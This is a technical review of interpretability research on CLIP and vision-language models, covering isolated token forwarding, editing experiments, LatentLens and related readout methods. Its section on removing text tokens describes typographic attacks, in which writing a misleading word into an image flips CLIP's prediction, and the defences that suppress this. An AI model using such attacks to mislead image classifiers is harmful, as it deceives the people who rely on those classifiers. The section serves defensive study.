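Moving the high-norm activity elsewhere left the scores on Pascal Context and ADE20K almost unchanged. In CLIP's own ViT-L/14, ClearCLIP's changes to the last block raised the ADE20K score from 1.2 to 15.0. The models and test settings differ, but ClearCLIP's effect is so much larger that high-norm tokens are unlikely to be the main reason for CLIP's poor patch labels.

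Blocking attention to the class token helped more than adding a register, even though it only slightly reduced the norms of the rogue tokens. This may be because ordinary patches also take in information about the whole image from the class token, which makes their labels less specific to what each patch shows.

### What the patches have already exchanged

Methods that change only the last block don't test whether a patch can be labelled without attention. In ViT-B/16, 11 of the 12 attention layers run as usual before MaskCLIP isolates a patch, and in ViT-L/14, 23 of the 24 do. By then a patch of brown fur may have received information from the dog's head, the lead and the person holding it, and its label may depend heavily on that information.

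Some further mixing of information between patches can help even in the last layer. In Zohra and colleagues' tests with ViT-B/16, labeling each patch from its own value scored 35.5 on VOC. Averaging that value with those of similar patches raised the score to 45.3, while using the layer's ordinary attention instead lowered it from 35.5 to 13.4. Whether attention improves a patch's label therefore depends on which tokens the patch attends to. CLIP's training does not optimize this for image tokens in the last layer, but it does in earlier layers, because later layers use the changes those layers make to the image tokens.

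## Forwarding one token through CLIP without attention

MaskCLIP cuts image tokens off from each other only in the last block. *INViTE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) forwards each token in isolation from any layer of CLIP and finds the text that best matches the result. The method needs no training or labelled data, and it gives a phrase for every token at every layer. It first appeared in a 2023 preprint under another title.

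It is harder to check that a phrase is right than to get one. Chen and colleagues therefore also edited the model by removing or replacing tokens that had a certain reading, then checked whether CLIP's prediction changed to match. These edits are better evidence than the readings alone.

### From a token to a phrase

The model is CLIP's ViT-B/32, which has 12 blocks and 50 tokens, counting the class token. Isolated forwarding starts from the vector of token $i$ after block $\ell$, so $u_\ell = z_\ell^i$. In every later block $k$, the token's own value takes the place of the attention output, and the MLP runs as usual:

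$$u'_k = u_{k-1} + W_O^k W_V^k\,\text{LN}(u_{k-1}), \qquad u_k = u'_k + \text{MLP}_k(\text{LN}(u'_k))$$

Here $W_V^k$ holds the value matrices of all the heads. After the last block, the method projects the vector into the shared image-text space and picks the closest text from a vocabulary $\mathcal{T}$ that the researcher supplies:

$$\hat t = \arg\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\; \cos\big(P\cdot\text{LN}(u_L),\; M_{\text{text}}(t)\big)$$

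If the token comes from the output of the last block, there are no blocks left to run, so the method is the same as the direct readout. The earlier the token is taken, the more the two methods differ.

Chen and colleagues number the layers from 1 to 13, where layer 13 is the output of the last block. Their layer 12 therefore holds the tokens that enter the last block.

It is unclear whether the isolated computation keeps the value term $W_O^k W_V^k\,\text{LN}(u_{k-1})$. An appendix describes the computation as limited to the MLPs and the normalisation. Taken literally, this would also drop the value term, and some readings might change.

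### Noise against unfamiliar input

Chen and colleagues tested how unfamiliar an isolated token is to the later blocks by removing attention between one layer and the next and measuring how far the average token moved. On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, the average class token moved by 0.083 and the average of the other tokens moved by 0.103. The class token also moved less than the other tokens on the three other image sets they tried.

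Chen and colleagues also plotted the tokens with t-SNE, which arranges long vectors on a plane so that similar ones stay close together. Tokens with and without attention mostly fell in the same regions. The gap between them was largest in the penultimate layer, which the researchers take as a sign that attention may do more there to combine concepts. They expect the readings to hold despite this gap because the small part of the network that remains is nearly linear.

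These measurements probably understate the problem. Two groups of tokens can have the same average even if every token has moved, for example if half move one way and half the other. Each measurement also covers removing attention from only one block, whereas a token isolated at layer 3 goes through ten blocks without attention, and the shifts could add up.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues add random noise to the token before each block, run the block 100 times and average the results:

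$$u_k = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=1}^{100} f_k(u_{k-1}+\epsilon_m), \qquad \epsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f_k$ is the isolated block, and $\sigma$ is the average shift they measured for that token position and layer.

The averaging only makes the block less sensitive to small shifts; it doesn't move the token back to where attention would have taken it. Suppose a block outputs 0 for any input below 1 and 1 for anything above, and removing attention moves a token from 1.01 to 0.99. Without noise, the output drops from 1 to 0, but with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average output drops only from 0.54 to 0.46.

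The noise vector is typically $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28, times as long as the average shift, because $\sigma$ applies to each of the vector's 768 numbers. Noise this large may be useful, since single tokens can move much further than the average does, but it could also blur the difference between similar concepts.

### When the reading can differ from the token

Chen and colleagues say that isolated forwarding retains a token's semantic information up to the final layer. This is true only if the token gains nothing from the rest of the image on the way, the remaining blocks preserve its meaning, and the closest text describes the result.

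The first condition holds by construction. Banayeeanzade and colleagues express it as a conditional independence. If $x$ is the input and $p$ the readout, then

$$p \perp x \mid z_\ell^i$$

The readout depends on the input only through the token's vector at layer $\ell$. The vector still contains any information that attention added before that layer.

The second condition doesn't follow from the first, because the MLPs keep working on the token. Suppose a token at layer 6 represents only "yellow" and "curved", each with a strength of 1, and an MLP at layer 10 computes

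$$\text{banana} = \max(0,\; \text{yellow} + \text{curved} - 1)$$

Isolated forwarding from layer 6 then returns "banana", although nothing at layer 6 represented a banana. The network might never form that concept when it runs normally, either. If the patch shows the wing of a taxi, attention at layer 8 would normally bring in "wheel" and "windscreen" from neighbouring patches, and the later MLPs would produce "taxi" instead.

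The reading therefore shows what the rest of the network computes from the token alone. This can differ from what the token represented at the layer where the isolation began.

MLPs can also remove information. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the class token of several OpenCLIP models and found that accuracy rose after attention layers and tended to fall after MLPs. A class token in a normal run differs from an isolated image token, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that MLPs simply preserve a token's meaning.

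The third condition is the weakest. Some text in the list is always the closest, so even a meaningless vector gets a phrase. If the best three cosine similarities are 0.21 for "runway", 0.20 for "parking" and 0.20 for "river", the method returns "runway" and doesn't show that the others were almost as close. A text that scores fairly high for every vector would also be returned too often.

The choice of vocabulary also affects the reading. For aerial photographs, Chen and colleagues took the texts from captions of aerial photographs, so a plausible answer was likely from the start. In another example, a token's reading was that the farm animals "seem to be enjoying the farm". The token can hardly contain evidence of enjoyment. Someone wrote that phrase about another picture, and it was the nearest one available.

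Running isolated forwarding on tokens from blank images would show which phrases the network and the vocabulary produce by default.

### Masking objects and comparing regions

Chen and colleagues ran two checks on VAW, a dataset of photographs with labelled objects. In the first, they masked the object named in a token's decoded text and measured how much the rank of that text changed. The change was 40% to 120% larger than with random masks.

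The readings therefore depend more on the named object than on an arbitrary part of the picture. The effect is moderate, with masking the object moving a text 1.4 to 2.2 times as many places as random masking did. Labelled objects are usually the most conspicuous things in a photograph, so masking one may disturb most tokens, whatever they represent. Masking a different labelled object in the same photograph would be a stricter control.

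The second check asked whether a token had drawn on the part of the image that its reading named. Attention rollout estimates this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, after adding the identity matrix to each to account for the residual connection:

$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

Row $i$ of $R_\ell$ estimates how much of token $i$ comes from each patch. Chen and colleagues rescaled these weights to run from 0 to 1 and kept the area above 0.9. If the token's reading was the name of a labelled object, they compared this area with the object's boxes:

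$$\text{IOP} = \frac{\text{area inside both}}{\text{area the token drew on}}$$

Chen and colleagues counted the tokens with a score above 0.75. The measure doesn't penalise a token for covering only part of an object. If a car fills ten patches and the token draws on two of them, the score is 1, whereas the usual intersection over union would be 0.2. Small areas can score well by chance, so they repeated the count with random masks of the same size as the boxes. The real boxes did much better.

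This is reasonable evidence that tokens decoded as "car" tend to have drawn information from cars in the image. Part of the advantage over a random mask could still come from CLIP attending to conspicuous objects in general, since a random mask often lands on sky or floor.

Rollout is only an approximation, because a patch can get a large attention weight and still contribute a value vector close to zero. The check also leaves out every reading that doesn't name a labelled object, so it doesn't measure how often a token on a dog decodes to "sofa" in a room without a sofa.

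### Removing tokens that read as text

CLIP can mistake a written word for the thing it names, and a typographic attack exploits this by putting a misleading word in an image. Chen and colleagues added white boxes with the word "ocean" in black to 100 satellite images of forests, then had CLIP classify each image as ocean, forest, runway, parking or residential. The attack changed the prediction to a wrong one in 95% of the images.

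They then replaced every token that read as "text", "a word" or a similar phrase with a vector of zeros. This corrected 97% of the images, while zeroing the same number of random tokens corrected 17%. Both edits insert zeros, so the effect of the zeros themselves can't explain the difference. With noise added to the readings, the edit replaced only about six tokens per image across all 12 layers, which have 50 tokens each.

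The method evidently finds the right tokens. But the list of phrases included "black text over white background", which is what the attack looked like. A simple detector of black marks on white might have found the same patches, and the experiment doesn't compare the readings with such a detector. The test was also easy, with one written word and five quite different classes. On photographs from ten ImageNet categories, each with the name of another category written on it, the edit improved accuracy by 35.2%.

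One example suggests how the word affects the prediction. Some tokens that attended to the written word "ocean" decoded to "lake-blue", and the class token eventually decoded to "ocean". This is only one example, and "lake-blue" may just have been the nearest phrase in the vocabulary.

Hufe and colleagues studied the same route on a larger scale. Their probes could barely recover the written word from the class token in the early layers, but accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99%. Accuracy for the actual object rose gradually. With Chen and colleagues' edit, however, about one token per image already read as text at layer 2. Some image tokens thus seem to encode the presence of writing long before the class token contains the word.

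Hufe and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that pass information about the word to the class token. They ranked the heads by how much of the class token's attention to the image fell on the writing, and removed the output of the highest-ranked heads from the class token. Removing at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images by up to 22.06% and lowered it by less than 1% on normal images.

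They also varied these heads' attention step by step. The more weight the class token kept on itself, the less the attack worked. This is good evidence that the heads move the word from the image tokens to the class token. The two results are consistent, since Chen and colleagues' edit removes the word from the image tokens and the later edit stops it from reaching the class token.

More recent defences also target these heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) finds them without labelled data and shifts their attention away from the image tokens. It reports improvements of up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP, with a loss of at most 1% on ordinary images.

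### Keeping only the tokens that read as hair

The second edit was meant to stop a classifier from using gender. Chen and colleagues trained a linear layer on CLIP's class token to distinguish grey hair from other hair in CelebA. In their data, grey hair was correlated with being male, and the classifier relied almost entirely on this correlation.

They then trained a new linear layer on an edited CLIP. At layer 12, they replaced every image token with zeros unless it decoded to one of seven phrases, such as "hair", "gray hair" or "hairstyle". They did this in both training and testing, and left the class token unchanged.

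| Group | Accuracy before | After the edit | After the edit, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with grey hair | 99.67% | 97.23% | 97.23% |
| Men with other hair | 15.85% | 74.01% | 74.80% |
| Women with grey hair | 19.68% | 58.00% | 66.56% |
| Women with other hair | 99.67% | 98.29% | 97.80% |

The accuracy of the worst group rose from 15.85% to 66.56%, a large gain for a change in a single layer. It's less clear that the readings were responsible. With noise, the edit removed an average of 43.58 of the 49 image tokens, and Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison with keeping five or six random tokens. Removing that much of the face might reduce the influence of gender whichever tokens remain.

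The class token is another reason for doubt. By layer 12 it had already collected information from the whole face over 11 blocks, so the edit could affect only what it collected in the last block. The new linear layer may have learned to rely more on that last update because the update now contained less about gender. Keeping random tokens, or tokens decoded as "nose", instead of hair tokens would show how much the choice of hair mattered.

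Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the vocabulary and the length of the list of hair words. Increasing either generally improved the edit, which worked best when the two were in balance. A token next to the hairline might be decoded as "hair" with a small vocabulary and "forehead" with a larger one, so which tokens count as hair depends partly on the vocabulary.

### Replacing cars with aeroplanes

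The third edit replaced one concept with another. In aerial images that CLIP classified as "highway", Chen and colleagues replaced each token that decoded as a car, truck or other vehicle with one that decoded as an aeroplane, picked at random from the same layer of images in the aeroplane class. With noise, they made about 24 replacements per image over the 12 layers, a quarter of them at layer 11.

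| Prediction | No edit | Random tokens replaced | Vehicle tokens replaced | Vehicle tokens replaced, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100% | 82% | 27% | 5% |
| Airport | 0% | 18% | 73% | 95% |

The choice of tokens matters, since replacing the same number of random tokens changed only 18% of the predictions. The improvement from 73% to 95% suggests that noise makes the readings more accurate, but it could also be that noise makes more tokens read as vehicles, so that the edit replaces more of them. Chen and colleagues give the number of replacements only for the version with noise, and a single random control can't match both versions if their numbers differ.

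They interpret the result as the model combining the concrete of the road with the aeroplane to arrive at an airport. They make similar claims about sequences of readings across layers. In one image, a token was decoded as "overpass", and the tokens it attended to most in the previous layer were decoded as "motor vehicle" and "valley". In another, the readings "black and white", "legs" and "grass" came before cows in a field.

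The chains are weak evidence. Chen and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and a high attention weight doesn't show that the model used what it attended to. The token may have represented an overpass before it attended to the vehicle. Every link also depends on the same decoding method, so a flaw in that method would affect them all.

The aeroplane edit avoids most of this. It changes one supposed ingredient and leaves the rest of the image alone. CLIP's ordinary prediction, which is made with attention on and comes from the class token, then shows whether the change mattered. Chen and colleagues don't mention exempting the class token, so they may have replaced it too wherever it read as a vehicle, which would have changed the prediction directly. Where they replaced only image tokens, attention must have carried the change to the class token. If the readings had been meaningless, replacing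 the vehicle tokens should have had no more effect than replacing random ones.

The result still has simpler explanations than composition. The percentages for the two labels add up to 100% in every column of the table, so CLIP may have been given only these two labels. In that case, anything that makes "highway" less likely makes "airport" more likely, and deleting the cars might be enough to produce the result. Zeroing the vehicle tokens without inserting aeroplanes would test this.

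The aeroplane tokens may also have already contained information about the airport. In aerial photographs, aeroplanes usually stand on aprons next to runways and terminals. A token from layer 11 of such a photograph has been through ten blocks of attention and could well represent an airport on its own, whatever it decodes to. Using aeroplanes photographed against plain backgrounds would reduce this risk.

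Even a clean aeroplane token could produce "airport" without any help from the road, because "aeroplane" and "airport" are close in meaning. Showing that CLIP combines the aeroplane with the road would require varying the surroundings as well. The road would be part of the explanation if aeroplane tokens changed the output from "highway" to "airport" but left "forest" unchanged, whereas the aeroplane alone would be enough if they changed "forest" to "airport" just as often.

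The experiment therefore supports the claim that the prediction for the whole scene depends on a few tokens with a recognisable meaning. Composition requires this dependence, which the example chains don't establish.

### Why the readings can fit when direct readouts are inverted

Schaffer and colleagues found that CLIP-B/32 gives aligned maps in only 2.3% of images, yet Chen and colleagues' readings of the same architecture seem to fit the objects. The results are compatible because the two studies used different paths and different tests.

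Running a token through the remaining blocks before reading it can reverse a map. In Schaffer and colleagues' toy classifier, every token normally attends equally to all $N+1$ tokens, and the value matrix multiplies by $(N+1)\alpha$. An isolated token gives its own value a weight of 1 instead of $1/(N+1)$, so its entry for class $i$ becomes

$$e^{\psi_{i,n}} + (N+1)\,\alpha\, e^{\psi_{i,n}}$$

After the output map has divided this by $\alpha$ and taken the logarithm, the score is

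$$S_n = \psi_{i,n} + \log\!\left(N + 1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) + \beta_i$$

The logarithm is the same for every patch and is defined for every $\alpha$ that the theorem allows. The patches therefore rank in order of their evidence, and the map is aligned on average whatever the sign of $\alpha$.

In the earlier example with $\alpha = -1$, the evidence for dog was 6 on the object patch and 1 on each of the two background patches. The direct readout gave 0.69 for the object and 1.95 for the background. With isolated forwarding, the object patch's value becomes $6 - 24 = -18$ and each background patch's becomes $1 - 4 = -3$. Dividing by −1 and taking logarithms gives 2.89 and 1.10, so the object now scores higher.

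This proves only that the same weights can give opposite maps along the two paths, and CLIP is more complicated. Liu and colleagues obtain usable local features from CLIP by measuring what each patch's values add to the class token, but they weight the values by the class token's attention. Isolated forwarding ignores that attention and keeps the residual term, which seems to cause much of the error in CLIP's patch labels.

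Chen and colleagues also differ in comparing texts within one token, as segmentation does, so tokens on the object could still be read correctly even if the map is inverted.

Finally, the overlap test uses the area a token drew information from, not the token's own position. Suppose a token on the road beside a car has attended mostly to the car and is decoded as "car". The test counts it as a success because that area lies inside the car's box. On a patch map, the same token is background with a high score for "car", and many such tokens would produce an inverted map. A model could therefore pass the overlap test because of the same tokens that invert its maps. The masking test has the same problem, since hiding the car also changes how a road token that drew on it is decoded.

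In deeper layers, a token's position probably doesn't match the source of its information. *FlowCut* (2025) found that image tokens generally attend to more distant patches as depth increases, and that their attention converges on the same few tokens that the class token attends to. Its explanation is that the class token collects information from the whole image and passes it on to the patches. If so, rollout could assign nearly the same source area to tokens all over the image, and a single object could account for many successes in the overlap test.

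Lee and Choi suggest why isolated forwarding might work better than the direct readout for tokens on the object. CLIP's loss reaches the image tokens through the class token. If the class token takes the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{0,j} v_j$, the training signal for patch $j$ along this path is proportional to its weight $\alpha_{0,j}$. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, tokens on the object that a sentence describes matched the representation of the whole image only weakly. Lee and Choi argue that these tokens receive a weaker signal and so keep more local detail. The remaining blocks might then turn this detail into something closer to a text. Their argument explains the weak match but gives no evidence of what the remaining blocks do with the detail.

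Testing whether a token's reading describes its own patch requires comparing the reading with that patch's correct label. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison by scoring segmentation with tokens isolated in the last block, where MaskCLIP labelled patches much better than unmodified CLIP but still got most of the area wrong. Scoring tokens isolated from earlier layers onward in the same way would show the depth at which the token for a patch on a car first reads as "car".

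## Isolating image tokens inside vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image together with text and answers in text. Most such models join two separately trained networks. A vision encoder, often CLIP's, turns the image into image tokens. A small network called the projector then converts each token to the vector length of a language model, which processes the converted tokens in one sequence with the words of the prompt. If $v_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$ and $e_1, \dots, e_T$ are the word vectors, the language model receives

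$$[\,\text{proj}(v_1),\, \dots,\, \text{proj}(v_N),\, e_1,\, \dots,\, e_T\,]$$

Each image token then passes through every layer of the language model, also called the decoder. The decoder ends in a map that scores every word piece in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply this map to an image token to see which word pieces score highest. They don't need to supply a list of texts, as they do with CLIP.

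In this section, "early" means early in the decoder. An image token at the first decoder layer has already been through the encoder, which in CLIP's ViT-L/14 has 24 blocks with attention across the whole image. Isolating a token inside the decoder removes only the decoder's attention, so it can't show whether a patch would be enough by itself.

Most language models let a token attend only to earlier positions. Image tokens are ordered from the top of the picture to the bottom, so the first ones can attend to few other patches, while the last can attend to nearly all of them. Isolating the tokens therefore changes more for patches at the bottom of an image than for those at the top. Some models, such as Gemma 3, instead let all the tokens of an image attend to each other.

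As in CLIP, training gives little reason to expect readable image tokens, because the loss usually scores only the words of the answer.

### How iLens reads a token

In November 2026, Banayeeanzade and colleagues applied isolated forwarding, which Chen and colleagues had used in CLIP, to the decoders of 14 models that accept images. Their method, iLens, takes one token from a chosen layer and uses the self-only mask in all the remaining layers. The softmax then has only one score to normalise, so the token's own value vector gets a weight of exactly one.

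As in CLIP, the readout depends on the image only through the chosen token's vector, but in a decoder that vector can also contain information from the prompt. In the visual tests, the instruction came before the image, so the image tokens could attend to it. For one dataset, the instruction included a request for "the shape and color of the objects", which may have made colour words more likely in every token. This could raise the scores of all the methods compared, but it does not favour iLens because they all read the same tokens.

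iLens also damps the last layers, because these increasingly prepare the next word of the output instead of describing the current token. It multiplies what each attention layer and MLP adds by a weight $w_\ell$:

$$w_\ell = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell/L \le 0.8\\[4pt] 0.01 + 0.99\,\dfrac{1-\ell/L}{0.2} & \text{if } \ell/L > 0.8\end{cases}$$

In a decoder with 36 layers, the first 28 keep their full weight, while layer 32 has a weight of 0.56 and layer 36 a weight of 0.01. The damped version runs the middle layers as they are and then gradually turns into a direct readout, so it differs slightly from the model's own computation.

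### The competing readouts

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared iLens with the logit lens and two more elaborate methods. One of these, Patchscopes (2024), inserts the chosen vector into a different prompt and lets the model continue with ordinary attention. Banayeeanzade and colleagues object that the token can then take in information from the new prompt. It can, but if that prompt is fixed and contains no part of the image, the readout still depends on the image only through the inserted vector. The prompt can make some words more likely, but it can't add information about other patches.

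The J-Lens is the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It replaces all the layers after $\ell$ with one matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ changes the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The original version averages this derivative over positions and 1,000 text prompts. The readout multiplies a vector by $J_\ell$ and applies the usual output map. In roughly the first third of the layers, the results were noisy even for text.

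An average derivative can miss what a nonlinear layer does. Suppose the later layers produce "red" whenever one coordinate is far from zero in either direction. The slope is positive on one side and negative on the other, so the average may be zero and the J-Lens would not respond to that coordinate. Isolated forwarding runs the later layers themselves, so it would return "red" in both cases.

### Pass@10 and emergence depth

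The tested concepts were shapes and colours in CLEVR (computer-generated scenes of simple objects), object categories in COCO, and attributes and verbs in Visual Genome (photographs with detailed annotations). For the annotation "man holding pole", the target verb was "hold".

At a given layer, Pass@10 is 1 if the target is among the ten highest-scoring vocabulary entries for at least one of the object's image tokens, and 0 otherwise. The reported value averages this score over examples and layers. First emergence depth, for which lower is better, is the first layer where Pass@10 reaches 1, as a percentage of the decoder's depth. Targets that never reach the top ten count as 100%.

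These are the averages over the five tasks for two models:

| Readout | Qwen3-VL-8B, Pass@10 | Qwen3-VL-8B, emergence depth | Qwen3.5-9B, Pass@10 | Qwen3.5-9B, emergence depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 21.13% | 68.06% | 23.55% | 66.85% |
| J-Lens | 13.28% | 82.38% | 38.76% | 55.20% |
| Patchscopes | 25.12% | 56.18% | 57.45% | 38.20% |
| iLens | 54.66% | 30.63% | 60.70% | 24.62% |

iLens leads by almost 30 percentage points on Qwen3-VL-8B but by only about three on Qwen3.5-9B. Its own scores are similar on the two models, so the difference comes mostly from Patchscopes, which does much better on the second. With 50 samples per task, a lead of three points is not strong evidence of a better method. On COCO the two were practically equal, at 80.79% and 80.01%. The lead in emergence depth on Qwen3.5-9B is clearer and suggests that iLens mainly helps in the earlier layers.

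Both measures are lenient. If an object covers 40 tokens, the top 10 words for each token give 400 chances per layer to include the right word, so Pass@10 can be high even when most of the object's tokens decode incorrectly. On Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens gave the target an average probability of only 7.77% over the object's patches, though this was well above the logit lens's 1.57%.

Emergence depth can also be low by chance, because a single success at an early layer is enough, even if the word disappears again at the next layer. For CLEVR colours in Qwen3-VL-8B, another baseline, which compares a token with the decoder's input word vectors, had a Pass@10 of 3.30% and an emergence depth of 49.16%. The logit lens succeeded more often, with a Pass@10 of 14.61%, yet its emergence depth was worse, at 80.97%.

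Results varied widely by type of concept. On Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens scored 77.62% for shapes, 77.06% for object categories, 59.33% for colours, 40.38% for attributes and 18.92% for verbs. The emergence depth was about 13% for shapes and 68% for verbs. A verb such as "hold" depends on two objects, so a single token may represent it less often. The score for verbs could also be low because a patch can have many reasonable descriptions that leave the verb out.

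### What damping the last layers changes

Without damping, iLens often did worse on both visual and text tasks, but no threshold was best for all of them. On two text tasks, damping improved the recovery of the intended concept, while leaving the last layers at full strength gave better predictions of the next word. This supports the reason for damping, but it also means that the score depends partly on whether a researcher wants to read the concept or the next word.

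Banayeeanzade and colleagues then damped the MLP and attention layers separately. On the visual tasks, damping only the MLPs gave an average Pass@10 of 59.2%, slightly better than the 57.1% from damping both. Damping only the attention layers was much worse, especially on CLEVR. Late MLPs thus seem to cause most of the degradation in visual readouts, perhaps because they turn a description into a prediction of what comes next. Whether the weight declined linearly, exponentially or along a cosine curve made little difference.

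Performance fell sharply when the contributions of all the remaining layers were set to zero, which turns iLens into the logit lens. The middle layers therefore do something useful to the token, but we can't tell from this result whether they translate a concept into the output vocabulary or build it from simpler parts. The ablations used the same tasks as the main comparison, so the default threshold of 0.8 may fit these tasks somewhat better than new ones.

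### Editing the colour and shape of an object

If a token's vector represents "red cube", changing it to "blue ball" should change the model's answer. To find the change, Banayeeanzade and colleagues calculate the log-odds $S$ of a word in the isolated computation and the gradient $g$ of $S$ with respect to the token's vector $h$. The edited vector is

$$\tilde h = h + \frac{S^* - S}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + 0.0001}\; g$$

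where $S^*$ is the desired log-odds. Raising a word's probability from 1% to 99% means raising its log-odds from about −4.6 to 4.6. If the gradient has length 2, the vector moves by 9.2/2, or 4.6. The edit first lowers the old word to a target of 1% and then raises the new one to 99%. These targets are only approximate because the formula treats the later layers as linear.

The test used up to 50 CLEVR scenes, each with one object whose colour and shape the model had named correctly. The researchers edited the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours towards a random new colour and shape, then ran the rest of the model normally, with full attention and no damping. Their score combines the rise of the new answer with the fall of the old one. It would be 100% if the new answer replaced the old one as the top answer in every scene and at every layer. On OmniGen2, a model that can both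 interpret and generate images, iLens scored about 50% and the best alternative less than 10%. iLens also led in nearly all the comparisons on the other four models.

This shows that the edited tokens can change the answer in an ordinary run. It's weaker evidence that iLens read the original tokens correctly, because its gradient was calculated at the position where the model gives its answer and so reflects how the token affects that answer. The logit-lens and J-Lens edits used a gradient at the edited token itself. In the text experiments, moving the iLens objective from the edited token to the answer position consistently made the edits stronger, so some of iLens's lead may come from this choice.

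The gradient might also give an unusual direction that produces the word "blue" without making the token represent a blue object. Asking the edited model several questions would help to rule this out. One text experiment did this by replacing France with China and then asking about the capital, language and continent. On Qwen3.5-9B, the iLens edit scored 26.29 and the best alternative scored 10.15. The visual test asked only for the colour and shape.

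### Comparing image tokens with words in context

A readout can also avoid the later layers. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (*LatentLens*, 2026) ran almost three million image captions from Visual Genome through each language model and stored the vectors of words at eight layers. To read an image token, they find the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. Each match comes with its sentence, so a token on a church tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

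The stored vectors come from several layers because context changes a word's vector from layer to layer. At the input, "stories" has the same vector in a caption about a building as in one about a book, but several layers later the two vectors differ. The logit lens and the comparison with input word vectors don't use this context.

Krojer and colleagues combined three language models with three vision encoders and trained only the projector for each pair. GPT-5 then judged whether the words each method gave for an image token described its patch. Across these nine models and six publicly available ones, it accepted 68% of the tokens with LatentLens, 32% with input word vectors and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine models, the share accepted with LatentLens was mostly between 60% and 85% at every layer, including the input. With the logit lens, it was below 25% in the early layers.

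Image tokens are therefore often readable before any decoder layer has processed them. Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens at the input were usually closest to word vectors from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than the words' input vectors. They call this the Mid-Layer Leap. Because of it, comparing image tokens with input word vectors can fail to reveal a concept even when it is present.

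The projector processes each token separately, so it can't add information from other patches. Krojer and colleagues got about the same results when they replaced it with a linear map, so the projector probably computes few new concepts. Tokens from CLIP's ViT-L/14 also became readable, although CLIP's own output map gives inverted patch maps. The encoder's tokens evidently contained the useful information already, in directions that a different linear map could use. The decoder might still recognise an object better after further layers, but many objects are readable without them.

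The judge's standard was generous, since it required only one suitable word among the five matches, and that word could name something elsewhere in the image or an abstract idea related to the patch. The judge agreed substantially with human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68), but people and the judge may both tend to see connections. Giving the judge words retrieved for a different image would show how many it accepts by chance.

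The method initially worked less well on some of the public models. In the two largest of these, only 33% to 35% of image tokens were readable on average. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the drops to "hub" neighbours, a few stored vectors that were closest to most image tokens whatever the image showed. Rescaling each coordinate to have the same mean and spread in image and text vectors removed the hubs, and the share of readable tokens then stayed at roughly 50% to 80%. The similarity measure was therefore partly responsible for the low readability in the original results.

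A model can have readable image tokens and still give poor answers. Tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, were about as readable as those from CLIP and SigLIP, but captions from models that used DINOv2 scored 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for models that used CLIP or SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information that LatentLens finds in the tokens.

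### Finding directions without a vocabulary

Some properties of a patch have no obvious word. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (*Beyond the Vocabulary*, 2026) looked for such properties with independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the tokens' scores are as statistically independent as possible. They applied it separately to every decoder layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, using 740 COCO images without a text prompt, then examined the 100 highest-scoring tokens on each direction.

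A direction counted as object-selective if most of those tokens belonged to the same category, and as position-selective if they came from nearly the same place in their images. In all three models, object-selective directions were common in the early layers and became rarer towards the middle. They became more common again in the late layers of LLaVA and Gemma but stayed rare in Qwen, where position-selective directions increased. Some directions responded to a colour, such as black, on different objects.

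A direction counts as object-selective even if all its top 100 tokens come from one picture. An image has 576 tokens in LLaVA and about 265 in Qwen, so a single large zebra could supply all 100. The main analysis also used 740 directions, as many as there were images, so some directions could respond to individual pictures. When Kitano and colleagues repeated the Qwen analysis with 74 and 265 directions, the percentages changed but the trends with depth remained. Requiring the top tokens to come from several images would be a more direct check.

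The early object-selective directions are consistent with the LatentLens result, since both methods find objects without the decoder's later layers. The later decline in Qwen is harder to interpret because, as Kitano and colleagues point out, object information may be spread over more directions instead of disappearing. iLens does recover objects from Qwen3-VL-8B over a wide range of layers. Kitano and colleagues did not change any of the directions to see whether the model's answers depend on them.

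### Training image tokens to match words

The logit lens does poorly on image tokens partly because ordinary training never asks them to predict a word for their patch. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, added this to the loss. For an object with the name $v$, let $B$ be the image tokens inside its box and $B^c$ the rest, and let $p_i(v)$ be the logit lens's probability of $v$ for token $i$ at the last layer. The extra loss is

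$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log p_i(v)\; -\; \frac{1}{|B^c|}\sum_{i\in B^c}\log\big(1-p_i(v)\big)$$

The first term rewards the right word inside the box, and the second penalises it outside the box. Training adds half of this loss to the usual loss.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki turned the resulting maps into outlines of objects described in a sentence. On the RefCOCOg dataset, adding the extra loss to ordinary fine-tuning raised the overlap with the true outlines from 54.5% to 65.9% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 51.1% to 60.2% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The models' general ability to answer questions hardly changed; in Qwen, accuracy on a standard test went from 80.6% to 80.9%.

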